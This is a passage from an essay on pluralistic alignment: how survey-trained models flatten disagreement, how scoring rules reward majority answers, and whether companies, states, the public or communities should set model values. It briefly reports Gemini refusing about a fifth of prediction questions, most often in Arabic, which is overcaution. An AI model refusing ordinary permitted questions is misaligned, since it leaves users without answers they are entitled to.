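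Wedgwood and colleagues' score can't detect this kind of failure. Their 21,008 results amount to one answer per question for each model, country and prompt. When the options have an order, the single answer closest to a divided public's answers is the median. A model therefore scores well by giving the median answer, whether or not it could also describe the disagreement.

Training on survey answers can make the problem worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters on answers from 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by country, sex, age, education and other details. For questions with ordered options, they measured the match between two answers $a$ and $b$ as

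$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of options. For other questions, the answers either matched or didn't. The same measure served as a diversity score when they compared the model's answers for people from different countries. The diversity score is 0 if those answers are always identical.

Training raised all six models' match with real people by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' diversity scores fell sharply, from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real people. After training, the models more often gave the same answer for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander.

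This score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement within one. Another of their results suggests that such disagreement disappeared. Real people used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models used between 1.06 and 1.71. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can't preserve disagreement within any country.

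One question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Just over half of the human respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gave this answer because it is close to most human answers. That explanation is incomplete, because the majority answer, "somewhat", would have been closer still.

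A score that compares one model answer with one person's answer can also encourage flattening. In the evenly split country, a model that always answers 3 and a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time both score 0.5. If the split is 60 to 40, always giving the majority's answer scores 0.60, while reproducing the split scores 0.52. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version will therefore choose one that leaves out the minority.

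Zhang and colleagues always took each model's most likely answer, which hides any less likely ones. They also did this before training, so it can't explain the whole decline. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, on 20 people per country, and a larger or more careful training set might do better. But other researchers have found similar effects. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses survey data from 12 countries, calls the loss of variation after post-training "consensus collapse". The earlier experiments with Democratic and Republican answers also produced models that exaggerated the majority's view.

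Matching the whole country's proportions isn't enough to represent the people in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people support an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures matches the national average of 50% but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### Who should decide

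Even a perfectly steerable model would need limits, and somebody has to set them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its main models. A constitution here is a written description of a model's intended values that developers use in training.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises Claude's constitution but argues that publishing values does not give a company the authority to choose them. The constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then those of users. A team in San Francisco decided the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. Abiri wants public institutions to choose the values instead, but does not settle on a particular kind of institution.

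Defenders of national models respond to this problem by arguing that an elected government is accountable to the model's users, who can vote the government out. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) makes this case using Denmark as its example. It argues that commercial developers are in practice "fully accountable nowhere" because they design their models to work in every country.

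Steering doesn't answer this objection, because it works only within the supplier's limits. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions, and its refusals were most common in Arabic. A user in Jordan can't overrule those limits or vote against the people who set them. Even Americans may have difficulty changing them through legislation. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of AI constitutions conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

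Critics reply that a nation does not have one set of values. Indians are divided over military rule, for example, so an Indian model that took either side would contradict a large part of the country. Winning an election gives a party the right to pass laws, but much less clearly the right to decide what a chatbot tells people about God or divorce.

A state may also build in its own values instead of its people's, as North Korea did with the surveillance functions in Red Star. An elected government faces a milder version of this temptation, since it could change what an official model says about its record before the next election. People who dislike one commercial chatbot can usually try another, but a pupil or benefit claimant may have to use the one the state provides.

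The defenders' best reply to the last point is that commercial models offer less choice than their number suggests, since American and Chinese models gave similar answers to general moral questions. Beltoff and colleagues propose that a national constitution should record disagreement within the country. The body writing it would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include at least one minority version with the same standing as the main text.

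A disagreement would count as contested only if it persisted after informed discussion, belonged to a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The same body would draft both the majority and minority versions, so that the minority did not get a badly written one. Keeping the losing positions would also make capture easier to detect, because outsiders could see if one group's views were the minority version in every edition and ask why.

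In Beltoft and colleagues' computer simulation of this process, the constitution remained stable when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. The critics' best reply is that this condition leaves out the main danger, because a government that wanted to control the model would begin by choosing who sat on that body. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that somebody has to design the process before it can give anyone authority.

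Critics can also point out that a private company sometimes resists a government. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. But Abiri concludes that such decisions should not depend on the courage of one chief executive, and notes that the published constitution doesn't necessarily apply to the models Anthropic supplies to the military.

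The case for the state as author therefore depends heavily on which state. It is much stronger for Denmark, where courts, newspapers and elections restrain the government, than for a country that already censors its press, though the case against the foreign company is the same in both.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask the public which values a model should have. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with 1,002 American adults in 2023. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, to propose 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 rules.

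*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem. They sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the levels of support in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail, even though most people in both groups agreed with it. A statement with 86% support in each would score 0.74 and pass. The rule protects a minority from having principles imposed on it, but it also removes most of the questions on which people disagree, so the resulting constitution covers what Americans already agreed on.

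About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own list, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The models were equally good at mathematics and language tasks, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

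But the public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, which fits the public's preference for impartiality. People may not want a model that shares their opinions, though a government that promises national values usually assumes that they do.

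Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a more international exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of difficult requests. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

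OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some after internal review, and postponed or rejected others. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, who all had to read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. The company says that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. It also suggests that future work could create several sets of defaults for people with different values, which would be closer to pluralism than one revised set.

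Anthropic's more recent consultations have been broader but less formal. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution and training. Anthropic also collected the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users, according to its *Societal Impacts*, but did not ask them to write rules. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment, even though that experiment had shown that public participation was practical.

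In all these exercises, the company kept the final decision. Beltoft and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ranking of forms of citizen participation by how much power they give people. Consultation ranks fairly low because the organisers can ignore the advice. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast AI should advance, but a similar assembly could write rules for models if companies agreed to follow them or the law required them to.

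### What each route can supply

The table compares these routes, along with open-weight models that communities modify for themselves, using the three kinds of pluralism.

| Route | Overton: the range of reasonable answers | Steerable: a chosen perspective | Distributional: a population's proportions | Who sets the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National model | Possible if its developers train for it | Possible, but small local models have gained little from prompts | A clear target population, but training can flatten its disagreements | The state or its developers |
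| Steering a shared model | Users can ask for several views | Works partly, and best on well-known contrasts | Weak, because answers vary less than people's do | The supplier |
| Public input | Can require balance, but may leave out disputed principles | Can decide which perspectives a model should offer | Not a natural result; the 2023 model became less representative | The supplier, unless the result is binding |
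| Open weights modified by communities | Possible by combining several models | Each community can train its own version | Possible only if each version has the right weight | Whoever modifies the model, within its licence |

National models have their clearest advantage in distributional pluralism, because a country can define its population and survey it. But ordinary training on survey answers seems to damage this kind of pluralism. A national model could offer Overton pluralism instead, which would probably suit a public service better. Beltoft and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism as one way for a model to handle contested provisions.

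There is little evidence that any method can steer a shared model towards the many values held within a particular country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to test it against. Four of them tested Overton pluralism for a general population, but none tested it for separate countries or for groups within a country.

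Open weights are the only route here that lets a community act without permission from a foreign supplier or its own government. A religious minority could train a model on its own teachings, and a language community spread over several countries could share one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that combines such models. A base model works with several community models, and another model merges their contributions into one answer. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present several views, which is simpler to run, but one developer again decides which views it presents.

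Communities have the same problems as nations, on a smaller scale. Their members disagree, their leaders may speak only for themselves, and their models may keep the base model's positions on anything the training did not cover. Poor communities may also be unable to pay for the work. If a public service combined their models, its developers would still have to decide which communities to include and how much space to give each one.
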